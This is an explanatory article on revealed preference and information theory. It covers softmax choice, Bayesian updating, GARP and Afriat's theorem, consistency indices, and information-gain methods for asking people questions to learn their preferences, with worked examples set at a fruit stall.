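# What choices reveal about an agent's preferences and what they leave hidden: information-theoretic accounts

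## Preferences, choices and the measurement of information

Revealed preference is the inference of what an agent wants from what it chooses. The idea comes from economics, where Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to rebuild consumer theory on observable choices alone. Computer scientists later took up a version of the same problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, in which they observe what an agent does over time and try to infer the rewards it was acting for. In both fields, behaviour usually doesn't fully determine what the agent wants. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon set out in 1948, offers a way to measure how much a choice reveals about it.

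A shopper at a fruit stall takes an apple when apples and oranges cost the same and are equally close. The seller sees her choice and will set tomorrow's prices tonight. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) build a formal game on a situation of this kind in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*. The seller has some reason to think that she prefers apples, and so to charge more for them. But he does not know how much she prefers them, which the right price depends on, or what she would have done if there had been pears. Perhaps she took the apple because it was at the front of the crate. If she noticed him watching, she may also have taken the fruit she likes less to keep the other one cheap.

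### From a ranking to a noisy choice

A preference is an agent's ranking of options, whether or not any choice has shown it. The shopper may rank apples above oranges on a day when she buys neither. Theorists usually require the ranking to be complete, meaning that any two options can be compared (ties allowed), and transitive, meaning that whoever ranks apples above oranges and oranges above pears also ranks apples above pears. If a ranking of finitely many options meets both conditions, a utility function, written U, can assign each option a number so that the better option always gets the higher number. Only the order of the numbers matters, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* points out. If U(apple) = 6 and U(orange) = 4 represent the shopper's ranking, then 600 and 1 represent it equally well. In problems that run over time, computer scientists assign the numbers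 to states of the world and the actions taken in them, and call the function a reward function.

Utility describes how the agent ranks things. What it does is its policy, a rule that gives its action, or its probabilities of acting, in each state. The simplest policy is always to take the option with the highest utility, but people get distracted and reach for the wrong crate, so many models leave room for error. The most common way to do so is softmax choice, which also goes by the names logit choice and Boltzmann-rational choice. It makes the probability P(a) of choosing option a proportional to exp(βU(a)). Written out in full,

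P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b)),

where the sum runs over every available option b. The parameter β, the inverse temperature, sets how reliably the better option wins. At β = 0 the shopper picks at random, and as β grows she comes ever closer to taking the better fruit every time. With two options only the difference in utility counts. For utilities of 6 and 4 and β = 0.7, she takes the apple with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.4)), or about 0.80.

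Softmax choice depends on the size of the gap between utilities as well as their order. A shopper with utilities of 600 and 1 has the same ranking as before, yet at the same β she would practically never take an orange. The gap therefore has an observable effect on how often she chooses the option with lower utility.

### What one apple is worth as evidence

Suppose the seller entertains just two possibilities. Either the shopper is an apple-lover, with utilities of 6 for an apple and 4 for an orange, or she is an orange-lover, with the numbers the other way round. Before she arrives he thinks the two equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives his belief about her utility function U after he has seen her choice a:

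P(U | a) = P(a | U) × P(U) / P(a).

An apple-lover takes an apple with probability 0.80, and an orange-lover takes one with probability 0.20. The seller initially gives each type a probability of one half, so the overall probability of seeing an apple taken is 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50. After she takes an apple, the seller's probability that she is an apple-lover rises from 0.50 to 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. If she takes another the next day, and the two choices are independent given her tastes, it rises to about 0.94.

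Entropy puts a number on the doubt he started with. For a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in bits. Two equally likely possibilities make one bit. After the first apple his beliefs stand at 0.80 and 0.20, and their entropy is 0.72 bits. Mutual information is the average drop in entropy about X that comes from seeing another quantity Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

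where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains on average once Y is known. Had she taken an orange, the seller would have been just as confident in the opposite direction, so the average remainder is again 0.72 bits and the mutual information between her tastes and her choice is 0.28 bits. A shopper who never slipped would have given him the whole bit, and one who picked at random would have given him nothing.

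Mutual information is an average over the choices she might make. For the effect of the choice she did make, one uses the KL divergence (named after Kullback and Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)).

With the seller's new beliefs as P and his old ones as Q, the KL divergence measures the size of his update. Here it is 0.28 bits, the same as the mutual information, but only because the example is symmetrical. If he starts out 90 per cent sure that she loves apples, seeing her choose an apple changes his beliefs by only 0.06 bits, while seeing her choose an orange, which he did not expect, changes them by 0.24. The average of these figures, weighted by the probability of each choice (0.74 and 0.26), is 0.10 bits, which is again the mutual information. Alon and colleagues use mutual information to measure how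 much a buyer's action reveals, and KL divergence to measure how much credence the seller gives it.

Both measures depend only on the probabilities of the possibilities. This is a limitation when studying preferences, because the measures show how much doubt has been removed but not whether it was worth removing. A seller who wavers between 6-and-4 and 4-and-6 has one bit of uncertainty, and so does a seller who wavers between 10-and-0 and 0-and-10, although the second stands to lose far more by getting his prices wrong. The psychologist Duncan Luce thought this was the main reason information theory had faded from his field. *Information Theory for Agents in Artificial Intelligence, Psychology, and Economics* (Harré, 2021) quotes his description of the theory's elements of choice as "absolutely neutral and lack[ing] any internal structure".

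When the seller considers more than two possibilities, a single choice tells him a lot about which fruit the shopper prefers but rather little about how strongly she prefers it. Alon and colleagues set up their seller's beliefs so that the utilities of the two fruits always sum to 10 and every value for the apple from 0 to 10 is equally likely beforehand. With β still at 0.7, seeing her choose one apple raises his probability that she prefers apples from 0.50 to about 0.90, and his average estimate of an apple's utility from 5 to about 7.3. He learns little about strength because a shopper who values an apple at 7 takes it 94 per cent of the time, while one who values it at 9 takes it more than 99 per cent of the time. Choices are more informative about strength when people must give something up to get what they prefer. Alon and colleagues give the example of a coworker who walks three blocks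 to a fancy café when the office has a free coffee machine, presumably because the good coffee is worth at least the walk.

### Why some preferences stay unrevealed

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from an agent's choices among available alternatives. An unrevealed preference is one that the observer cannot determine from those choices, for any of three different reasons.

Sometimes no observed choice gives evidence about a preference because the relevant option has never been available. If the seller has never offered pears, the remedy is to offer some. But for some preferences, no possible choice could give evidence. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, describe a game in which two players each pick a or b. For example, two friends might each go to one of two cafés without being able to talk first. Both most prefer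 meeting at café a, then meeting at b, and least prefer missing each other. The first friend's choices can show that she goes to whichever café she expects her friend to choose. They cannot show that she would rather meet at a than at b, because she does not control where her friend goes. The economist Schipper concludes more generally that standard economics has content that no choice procedure can reveal. One can ask the first friend where she would rather meet, but her answer would be a stated preference, which she reports without having to live with the option she names. A wish for privacy or status can also affect people's answers.

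In other cases, an observer sees many choices but can explain them in several ways. If the apples always lie at the front of the crate, a year of choosing apples is as good evidence for laziness as for taste. The seller can distinguish the two by swapping the fruit round, but varying the options does not always help. Suppose the shopper takes apples half the time and oranges the other half. She may be indifferent, or she may find the two impossible to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test, which goes back to the philosopher Ruth Chang, in which the observer adds a small bonus, such as a coin, to one option. If the shopper was indifferent, she should now take the apple with the coin every time. If she could not compare the fruits, she may continue to take either. The test assumes that the observer knows what the coin is worth to her and that she chooses without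 error, since a softmax chooser with a low β would also continue to take either fruit.

Finally, the agent may hide its preferences. A shopper who loves apples and knows that the seller will set prices based on her choices can take an orange today to buy an apple more cheaply tomorrow, as some buyers do in Alon and colleagues' game. Bayes' rule still holds, but the seller has applied it with the wrong P(a | U) because he assumed that she thinks she is unobserved. Observing her for longer will not correct this unless he changes his model of her to include what she expects him to infer. If she takes the orange whatever her tastes, the mutual information between her tastes and her choice is zero, and the seller can do no better than leave his prices unchanged.

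### A pattern of choice or a state of mind

All this assumes that a preference lies behind the shopper's choice, and that the seller can be right or wrong about it. On the behavioural view, however, to say that she prefers apples is only to say that she chooses them, or would choose them, when oranges are available. In a passage that Harré reproduces, the game theorist Ken Binmore says that we describe her as preferring apples, and give them the larger utility, because she chooses them. He calls the opposite idea, that she chooses apples because she prefers them, the Causal Utility Fallacy.

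The best reason for considering only choices is that the theory can then cover a wide range of agents. People differ in what goes on inside them, but a theory that, in Binmore's words, "pays attention only to what people do" can cover them all without guessing at those differences. It can also cover firms and machines. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer went further in 2008, defending what they called mindless economics. In their view, only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, and two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory.

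Rubinstein and Salant distinguish behavioural preferences, the ranking that an agent's choices are consistent with maximising, from mental preferences, the agent's actual attitude towards the options. Economists usually assume that the two coincide, but Rubinstein and Salant think they can differ. For example, someone who receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order might pick A without opening either file, because they like whatever is on top of the pile. An observer would wrongly conclude that A seemed the better candidate to them. In a more extreme example, an agent has a clear idea of what would make it happy but consistently picks the option that makes it least happy, because of a fault in its "operating system" or a badly chosen rule of thumb. Its choices fit a ranking perfectly, but that ranking is the reverse of its mental one, and Rubinstein and Salant find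 it absurd to treat it as a guide to the agent's well-being.

This is the hardest case for Gul and Pesendorfer's second claim. An agent that minimises U and an agent that maximises −U make the same choices in every situation, so Gul and Pesendorfer's criterion counts them as one theory, though most people would see two. A seller who only wants to forecast sales doesn't need to know which is true, but anyone who wants to help the agent does.

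Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the mental view without appealing to welfare. They hold that preferences, like electrons, are real even though nobody observes them directly, and that they help to explain behaviour. Their best argument separates the evidence for a theory from what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Choices can likewise be evidence for preferences without being what preferences are. A science can also go beyond the evidence it began with, and Dietrich and List see no principled reason to exclude what people say or what physiology and neuroscience can measure.

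Defenders of the behavioural view have answered some of these objections. Critics often object that nobcan infer preferences from choices without knowing what the agent believes. For example, a shopper who bites into a wax apple, thinking it is real, has not shown a preference for wax. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that this objection establishes only a limited mentalism about how to describe the agent's options, and that preference itself can still be interpreted behaviourally. Critics also object that the view makes explanation circular, since "she took the apple because she prefers apples" would mean only "she took the apple because she takes apples". Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that this objection assumes the wrong account of explanation. On a unificationist account, one explains a choice by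 fitting it into a single pattern with many others, and no hidden cause is needed.

Thoma's concession covers more cases than it might seem to. If one describes the options in the pile as "top file" and "bottom file", one can correctly infer a preference from the choice. The shopper who takes an orange to mislead the seller also reveals what she wants, provided that one describes her option as "an orange today and a cheap apple tomorrow". But if an agent works against its own happiness, its choices suggest a reversed ranking that no description of the options can correct. Here the behavioural view can only deny that the agent had a preference that its choices misrepresented.

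The two views also differ on which agents have preferences. The 2012 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counted preferences as states of mind and attributed them only to humans and perhaps to higher animals. On that account, machines, plants and institutions may behave in ways from which one can reconstruct a preference without having any. For a behaviourist, a machine that chooses consistently has preferences in the same sense as the shopper does.

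## Testing choices for consistency and recovering a utility function

Consumer theory has an exact test of whether someone chooses consistently, and it needs only a record of prices and purchases. Samuelson set out the first version, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, in 1938. It requires that a shopper who buys one basket of fruit when she could have afforded a second does not buy the second when she can afford the first. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function that explains every purchase in a finite list, provided the list meets a somewhat stronger condition.

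### From Samuelson's axiom to Afriat's theorem

A bundle is a list of quantities, such as four apples and one orange. On day t, the shopper buys bundle xₜ at prices pₜ, and pₜ·x is the cost of a bundle x at those prices. If pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, she could have bought xₛ for the same money or less, so her purchase shows that she ranks xₜ at least as high as xₛ. If xₛ was strictly cheaper, she ranks xₜ strictly higher, because she could have bought xₛ and spent the change on more fruit. She violates the weak axiom if one purchase shows that she ranks xₜ at least as high as xₛ and another shows that she ranks xₛ strictly above xₜ.

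Checking purchases in pairs can miss an inconsistency. Suppose the shopper has 2 coins a day and always buys the middle-priced fruit. On Monday an orange costs 1, an apple 2 and a pear 3, so she takes the apple. On Tuesday a pear costs 1, an orange 2 and an apple 3, so she takes the orange. On Wednesday an apple costs 1, a pear 2 and an orange 3, so she takes the pear. She has ranked apples above oranges, oranges above pears and pears above apples. Yet no two days contradict each other, because on each day the fruit ranked above her choice cost more than she had.

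The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out preference cycles of any length that include a strict preference. If a chain of purchases from x₁ to x_K reveals that each bundle is at least as good as the next, then under GARP the purchase of x_K cannot reveal that x_K is strictly better than x₁. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) that the weak axiom already guarantees this when there are only two goods.

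Afriat's theorem states that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there are numbers uₜ and λₜ, one pair for each purchase and every λₜ positive, such that for all s and t

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

uₜ is the utility of the bundle xₜ, and λₜ is the utility of one more coin on day t. The inequality limits how much better xₛ can be than xₜ to the extra money xₛ would have cost on day t, converted into utility at the rate λₜ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) gives a short derivation for smooth utility functions with diminishing returns. Such a function never rises above its tangent at the chosen bundle, and because that bundle is the best affordable one, the tangent's slope is proportional to the prices.

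Anyone who has found the numbers can write down a utility function that fits:

U(x) = minₜ [uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)].

Every bundle x that she could have afforded on day t has pₜ·(x − xₜ) ≤ 0, so its utility is at most uₜ, the utility of the bundle she bought. This function is continuous and strictly increasing. It is also concave, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is worth at least the corresponding average of their utilities. The theorem therefore implies that if any utility function on which more is better can explain a finite list of purchases, a concave one can too, so such a list cannot reveal that a shopper dislikes variety.

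Given data on prices and bundles, each solution of the inequalities gives a utility function. Finding a solution is a routine linear programming problem. Krishnamurthy uses this method to study a radar that adapts its signal to its target. The observer's manoeuvres serve as prices and the radar's responses as bundles, and the observer tries to infer what the radar is maximising. Krishnamurthy recommends keeping the whole set of utility functions because any single estimate would be arbitrary.

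### Two purchases that leave the ranking open

On the first day an apple costs 1 and an orange 2, and the shopper buys four apples and one orange. On the second day an apple costs 2 and an orange 1, and she buys one apple and four oranges. The two bundles would have cost:

| Prices (apple, orange) | Four apples, one orange | One apple, four oranges |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 6 | 9 |
| (2, 1) | 9 | 6 |

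She spent 6 each day, and the theory treats that amount as her budget. She therefore could not have afforded either day's bundle on the other day. Because she never chose one bundle when she could have bought the other, her purchases are consistent, but they do not reveal which bundle she prefers.

Afriat's inequalities give the same result. They reduce to u₂ ≤ u₁ + 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 3λ₂. With both λs set to 1, u₁ may exceed u₂ by up to 3 or fall short of it by up to 3. Taking u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 0, and writing a for apples and o for oranges, gives

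U(a, o) = min(a + 2o − 4, 2a + o − 6),

which assigns 2 to the apple-heavy bundle and 0 to the other. Taking u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 2 gives a function that explains the purchases equally well and ranks the bundles the other way round. Deb, Kitamura, Quah and Stoye, in *Revealed Price Preference* (2018), state the general rule. Purchases reveal a ranking of two bundles exactly when every utility function that fits them (and on which some small change is always an improvement) agrees on that ranking.

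Suppose she swaps the purchases. At prices (1, 2) she now pays 9 for one apple and four oranges, when four apples and one orange would have cost 6. At (2, 1) she pays 9 for four apples and one orange, when one apple and four oranges would have cost 6. Each purchase implies that she strictly prefers the bundle she bought to the other one. Afriat's inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂, and adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible for positive λs. No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit can explain her choices.

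That last condition matters because a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles could buy anything. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a constant utility function fits every possible record, so a record can fail the test only if the observer assumes that the shopper would rather have more. The observer must also assume that she can spend her change. In their example, a consumer who can buy only whole units takes one unit of good A at prices (3, 2) and one unit of good B at (2, 3). She buys the more expensive good both times, which violates GARP. But the coin she could have saved would have bought nothing, and she may not care which good she gets. That explanation doesn't work for the shopper with the swapped purchases, who could have saved three coins each day, enough for three more pieces of fruit.

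### What a finite record leaves open

Consistent purchases limit what the shopper will buy at prices the seller has not yet tried. Suppose she made the two original purchases, and the seller now charges 1 for either fruit when she has 5 to spend. She will not buy five apples, because on the first day they would have cost 5 and she spent 6 on four apples and an orange instead. Similar reasoning rules out five oranges. Any bundle with at least one of each remains possible. A well-chosen third purchase can also show which of the two original bundles she prefers. If at prices (3, 2) she pays 14 for the apple-heavy bundle when the orange-heavy one costs 11, she prefers the apple-heavy one.

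If a shopper makes no mistakes, her purchases can't show how much she prefers one option to another, because only the order of her utilities affects what she buys.

A single choice between two options also cannot show whether an agent prefers the option it took or likes both equally. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) describe an experimenter who offers a subject a series of pairs of options. The subject must take exactly one option from each pair, so a subject who takes x over y may have been equally happy with y.

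A shopper who chooses one bundle over another may have been unable to compare them, in which case her ranking is incomplete. Purchases that satisfy GARP can never prove this, because Afriat's theorem guarantees that some complete ranking fits them. Some violations, however, look like indecision. Suppose that when apples cost 1 and oranges cost 2, the shopper pays 6 for two of each, though four apples and an orange would also cost 6. The next day apples cost 2 and oranges cost 1, and she pays 9 for four apples and an orange, though two of each would cost only 6. The second purchase ranks the apple-heavy bundle strictly higher, while the first, on the usual reading, ranks the even bundle at least as high. Together they violate GARP, but there is no contradiction if she couldn't decide on the first day and picked arbitrarily.

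A weaker test allows for this by counting only strict comparisons and forbidding cycles among them. The shopper passes it. Dziewulski showed in 2023 that an agent passes this test exactly when its choices fit a form of approximate maximisation, in which it may take an option whose utility is below the best available by up to some threshold. Dziewulski and colleagues give imprecision, vague judgement and incommensurability as possible reasons for the shortfall, and the shopper's purchases are consistent with all three. This also weakens Chang's coin test, since a shopper who keeps taking either fruit may have a complete ranking but not notice so small a difference.

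### What more data settle

With enough choices, Alice can sometimes learn Bob's whole ranking. Chambers and colleagues prove this under two main conditions. First, her experiments must eventually include options arbitrarily close to every possible option, and must offer Bob every pair of the options they include. Second, she must consider only a restricted class of rankings. No ranking in the class can have indifference across a whole region, so near any two options there must be two others with a strict preference between them. The class must also be closed, meaning that no sequence of rankings in it converges to one outside it. Whichever rankings from the class Alice then fits to more and more of Bob's choices, they will converge to the same ranking, which is Bob's if his is in the class.

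Without the requirement of a closed class, the result fails. Suppose the options are numbers from 0 to 1, Bob always chooses the larger, and Alice never offers 0. After any finite number of questions, she can still fit a utility function that starts at 1 for option 0, falls to 0 just below the smallest number she has offered, and then rises back to 1. This function explains every answer but ranks Bob's worst option among his best. A question with a smaller number will refute it, but Alice can then fit another that falls to 0 even closer to option 0. The fitted rankings converge to one that still puts 0 at the top. Chambers and colleagues show that, whatever Bob prefers, some sequence of fitted rankings explains all his answers but converges to total indifference.

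More data therefore help only alongside assumptions about what Bob could want. Some assumptions are mild, such as that he always prefers more of every good. The result also holds when Bob makes errors, provided that he takes the better option more than half the time and that Alice almost never draws a pair between which he is indifferent. She then picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of his choices. Andreu Mas-Colell had already proved a convergence result for shoppers with budgets in 1978, under a condition that limits how sharply purchases respond to income. Infinite data can also reveal features that finite lists cannot. Philip Reny showed in 2015 that GARP is still the right test for an increasing utility function, but some infinite records satisfy it and have no concave utility function.

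Recovering a utility function is harder than recovering a ranking. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) gives an example in which the analyst has the right ranking at every step but still ends up with the wrong utility function. At each step, the analyst shrinks the differences between the utilities and adds a constant to keep their overall size the same. Every function in the sequence represents the ranking correctly, but the limit is a constant function, which represents an agent who is indifferent among all the options.

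Their remedy is to study gambles over sums of money. The analyst then knows in advance that more money is better, and can set the utility of the smallest sum to 0 and of the largest to 1. With this scale fixed, the fitted utilities converge whenever the fitted rankings do, for a broad class of models of choice under uncertainty. If Bob maximises expected utility, gambles can also show the relative size of his utility differences. For example, if he finds a sure 40 dollars as good as an even chance of the largest sum or the smallest, then 40 dollars has a utility of 0.5. This measures his attitude to risk on an agreed scale, but does not show whether he cares about money more than Alice does.

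### Scoring purchases that nearly pass

Real purchases often violate GARP, but the axiom doesn't distinguish small violations from large ones. The most popular measure of severity is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. It uses a number e between 0 and 1, and counts the purchase of xₜ as ranking it above xₛ only if xₛ would have cost at most e times what the shopper spent on xₜ. Lowering e removes comparisons, and the index is the highest e at which no circle remains. For the swapped purchases the index is 2/3, because the shopper spent 9 each day when the other bundle cost 6.

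An index of 0.8 establishes that some utility function ranks each purchase at least as high as everything that cost less than 80 per cent as much at the time. Researchers commonly read it as a sign that the consumer wasted 20 per cent of her income, which Echenique (2021) argues is a mistake in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*. In his example, a consumer spends 1 on each of two occasions. Her second bundle would have cost 0.5 on the first occasion, and her first bundle would have cost 0.8 on the second. She chose each bundle when the other was cheaper, so her choices contradict each other. The index is 0.8 because removing the weaker comparison resolves the contradiction. But if she had bought each bundle on the other occasion, she would have spent 1.3 instead of 2, a saving of 35 per cent.

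The index also ranks people badly. Echenique imagines Alice and Bob, who have the same two conflicting sets of tastes, shopping in ten periods. Alice acts on one set in nine of the periods, while Bob alternates between the two. Alice is more consistent, but both score 0.8. A perfect score does not guarantee that choices satisfy GARP, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes. The undecided shopper in the earlier example violates GARP, but her index is 1 because one of her two comparisons rests on an exact tie in cost, and any e below 1 removes that comparison.

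*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) compares several other measures that count the money differently. One is the money pump index, the amount a trader could extract from an inconsistent buyer. In the swapped example, the trader buys each bundle for 6 on the day the shopper does not want it and sells it to her for 9 on the day she does. The trader makes 6 in total, a third of the 18 the shopper spends. The minimum cost index is the smallest total value of comparisons that must be deleted to remove every cycle. Here deleting one comparison, worth 3, is enough, so the index is a sixth of her spending. These indices measure different quantities, and none is simply the amount of irrationality.

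### When passing means little

A record can also pass because it had little chance of failing. Suppose the shopper has 6 to spend at each of the two sets of prices and picks a point at random on each budget line. She violates GARP only if she buys fewer than two apples on the day when apples are cheap and fewer than two oranges on the day when oranges are cheap. Each happens with probability 1/3, so she passes eight times in nine even though she has no preferences. If her income rises enough between the two days that the second budget line lies entirely outside the first, she cannot fail.

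Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 to measure the power of the test by generating random purchases on the same budgets and counting how many violate the axiom, a method that *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) describes. Power also matters when interpreting historical results. Echenique cites a 1981 study in which Steven Landsburg used revealed preference theory to argue that British tastes stayed stable from 1900 to 1955. Landsburg's result is good evidence of stable tastes only if the budgets of different years crossed often enough for a change in tastes to show up as a violation.

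Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that GARP becomes easier to satisfy as the number of goods grows. In their illustration with two budgets, 82 per cent of all possible behaviour satisfies GARP with two goods and about 95 per cent with three. For a fixed number of purchases, the share approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as goods are added, provided that relative prices stay within bounds and continue to vary. A violation requires a circle of revealed preferences, and every circle contains at least one comparison in which the shopper could have afforded the other bundle even though goods were, on average, more expensive than on the day that bundle was bought. That bundle must therefore be concentrated on the few goods that were relatively cheap. When there are many goods, most possible ways of dividing a budget spread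 it too widely for that, so few of them produce a violation.

Crawford and Tian find a large effect in simulations based on supermarket scanner data. Changing a study's design can slow the loss of power but cannot prevent it. Their measure weights every division of the budget equally, but real shoppers do not choose every division equally often, so it does not estimate how often people would pass. It does show that passing on a few purchases of many goods is very weak evidence that a shopper maximised utility.

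### Redescribing the options

The observer always has to decide when two options are the same, and critics object that this makes the test empty. If "four apples on Monday" and "four apples on Tuesday" count as different goods, then the shopper with the swapped purchases never faced the same bundle twice, and no record of one purchase a day could show that anyone was inconsistent. Similarly, Echenique argues that sufficiently unstable preferences can explain any data.

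The objection is correct about unlimited redescription, but if an observer dates every option, Monday's purchase carries no information about Tuesday's, and the seller can't use it to set his prices. A redescription is useful only if it names a feature that the shopper cares about and applies it to all her purchases, and then it can itself be tested. Suppose someone suggests that she also cares about the money she has left, so that each option is a bundle together with what she pays for it. *Revealed Price Preference* develops a model of this kind. Dziewulski and colleagues give the test for it, which counts one day's prices as better for her than another's if they would have made the other day's bundle cheaper. The swapped purchases fail this test as well. She paid 9 for each bundle when it would have cost 6 at the other day's prices, so each set of prices counts as better for her than the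 other.

A more detailed description can even expose behaviour that would otherwise pass a consistency test. Dziewulski and colleagues consider a consumer who buys one unit of money payable in state A of the world, when a unit costs 2 in state A and 1 in state B. A single purchase cannot violate GARP. But suppose the observer knows that the two states are equally likely and that the consumer cares only about the chances of getting each sum. For the same price, she could have bought two units payable in state B, which would have given her the same chance of twice the prize. The observer must get this knowledge of the probabilities and her preferences from outside the record of purchases. Thoma's limited mentalism is useful here because the observer needs some idea of what the agent takes itself to be choosing between before judging whether its choices are consistent.

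## How many bits a choice carries about preferences

A choice between two options has only two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit about the agent's preferences. An observer can use this limit to calculate the fewest choices that could answer a question about those preferences. For example, ten options can be ranked without ties in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. If the observer considers every ranking equally likely, their uncertainty is log₂(10!), or about 21.8 bits, so they need at least 22 pairwise choices to be sure of learning the full ranking. A sorting method that Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959 never needs more than 22, whereas asking about every pair would take 45.

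Choices from larger menus can carry more information, up to log₂ N bits for N options. If an agent picks its favourite of ten options, then its favourite of the remaining nine, and so on, nine choices give the whole ranking. The first choice carries 3.3 bits, and the last, between the two worst options, carries 1 bit.

Counting bits gives a minimum number of questions, but some kinds of question cannot achieve it. An observer who only wants to know the favourite of the ten options lacks 3.3 bits, so he needs at least four yes-or-no answers. If he can only observe pairwise choices, he needs nine, because each of the other options must lose at least once before he can identify the favourite. The first pairwise choice carries a full bit about the ranking but only 0.2 bits about the favourite, since it rules out one candidate and doubles the probability of another.

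### How slips lower the yield

These figures assume an agent that never makes mistakes. Suppose instead that an agent follows the softmax rule and prefers either A or B by 2 units of utility, and that the observer considers the two preferences equally likely. At β = 0.5, the agent takes the better option 73 per cent of the time, and one choice reveals about 0.16 bits, less than a fifth of the 1 bit that an error-free agent's choice would reveal. At β = 2, it takes the better option 98 per cent of the time, and one choice reveals about 0.87 bits.

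Mutual information is symmetrical, so one can compute it from the observer's uncertainty about the choice Y instead of his uncertainty about the utility function U:

I(U;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|U).

H(Y) is the observer's uncertainty about what the agent will do, and H(Y|U) is the part of that uncertainty that comes from noise in the agent's behaviour. In the example, H(Y) is one bit, of which noise accounts for 0.84 bits at β = 0.5 and 0.13 bits at β = 2.

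Noise raises the minimum number of choices. If each comparison among the ten options is right 73 per cent of the time, it supplies at most 0.16 bits, so getting 21.8 bits takes at least 137 comparisons. At 98 per cent accuracy, the minimum is 26. Accepting some risk of error lowers the minimum only slightly. By Fano's inequality, which relates the chance of a wrong guess to the remaining entropy, an observer who accepts a 10 per cent chance of getting the ranking wrong still needs at least 120 comparisons at 73 per cent accuracy.

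Repeating a question also gives less new information each time. At β = 0.5, the first choice between A and B gives 0.16 bits and the second adds only 0.13, because the observer can already partly predict the answer. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) makes the same point about robots that learn from people's comparisons.

If the observer is certain what the agent will choose, H(Y) is zero and the choice reveals nothing. Suppose the seller at the fruit stall knows that a shopper prefers apples to oranges but not by how much. He thinks an apple is equally likely to be worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 coins more to her than an orange. He can charge extra for apples and see whether she still takes one. The table shows how much information her choice carries if she never makes a mistake, and if she follows the softmax rule with β = 1 and a coin is worth one unit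 of utility.

| Extra charge for an apple | Bits if she never slips | Bits under softmax choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 coins | 0 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 coins | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 2.5 coins | 1 | 0.18 |

At half a coin, a shopper who never slips will take the apple whatever her exact valuation, so the seller learns nothing from her choice. A shopper who does slip reveals a little, because she takes the orange more often if she values the apple only slightly more. If the seller was sure that she never slips and she takes the orange anyway, he can't use Bayes' rule to update his beliefs, because he would have to divide by a probability of zero, and he can only conclude that his model of her was wrong.

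### Choosing the next question

An observer who controls the options can use the same calculation to decide what to offer next. The expected information gain of a question is the mutual information between the agent's preferences and the agent's answer, given everything the observer has learned so far. In the table's example, the seller should charge 2.5 coins extra. If the shopper never makes a mistake, one more question will then reveal her exact valuation.

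Choosing the question with the least predictable answer maximises H(Y) but ignores the noise. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) warns that this favours questions to which people give noisy answers. Someone who must choose between two identical apples is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but her choice reveals nothing about her. An answer can also be unpredictable for reasons unrelated to what the questioner wants to learn. In *BED-LLM* (2025), Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues consider an interviewer who wants to learn someone's taste in films and asks about ice cream. People's answers vary a great deal, but if taste in ice cream is unrelated to taste in films, the expected information gain is zero.

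A question can also be worth asking because its answer gives information about many preferences at once. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) contrasts a method that asks about the most uncertain preference with one that chooses questions to maximise information about the hidden structure connecting all the preferences. If a new user's preferences tend to go together, the second method can learn about several of them from one answer.

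Robotics researchers have turned the idea into working algorithms. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use it to teach a robot what a person wants it to do. The procedure, which *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) also describes, runs as follows:

1. The designers describe each possible trajectory of the robot by a list of features. For a car these might include its speed and its distance from other cars. They assume that the person's reward for a trajectory is a weighted sum of the features, and start with a probability distribution over the weights.
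2. For a candidate pair of trajectories, the program calculates the entropy of the person's answer under the current distribution. It then subtracts the average entropy the answer would have if the weights were known.
3. The program searches for the pair with the largest difference and shows it to the person, who picks the trajectory they prefer.
4. The program updates the distribution by Bayes' rule and returns to the second step. It can stop once further questions have become redundant or cost more than they are worth.

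The subtraction in the second step also makes the questions easier. If two trajectories seem about equally good to the person, the answer will be noisy even if the weights are known, so the pair gets a low score. *Asking Easy Questions* describes this as a balance between how much the robot would learn from a correct answer and how confidently the person can answer. In simulations and a user study, Bıyık and colleagues found that the method produced easier questions and learned the reward faster.

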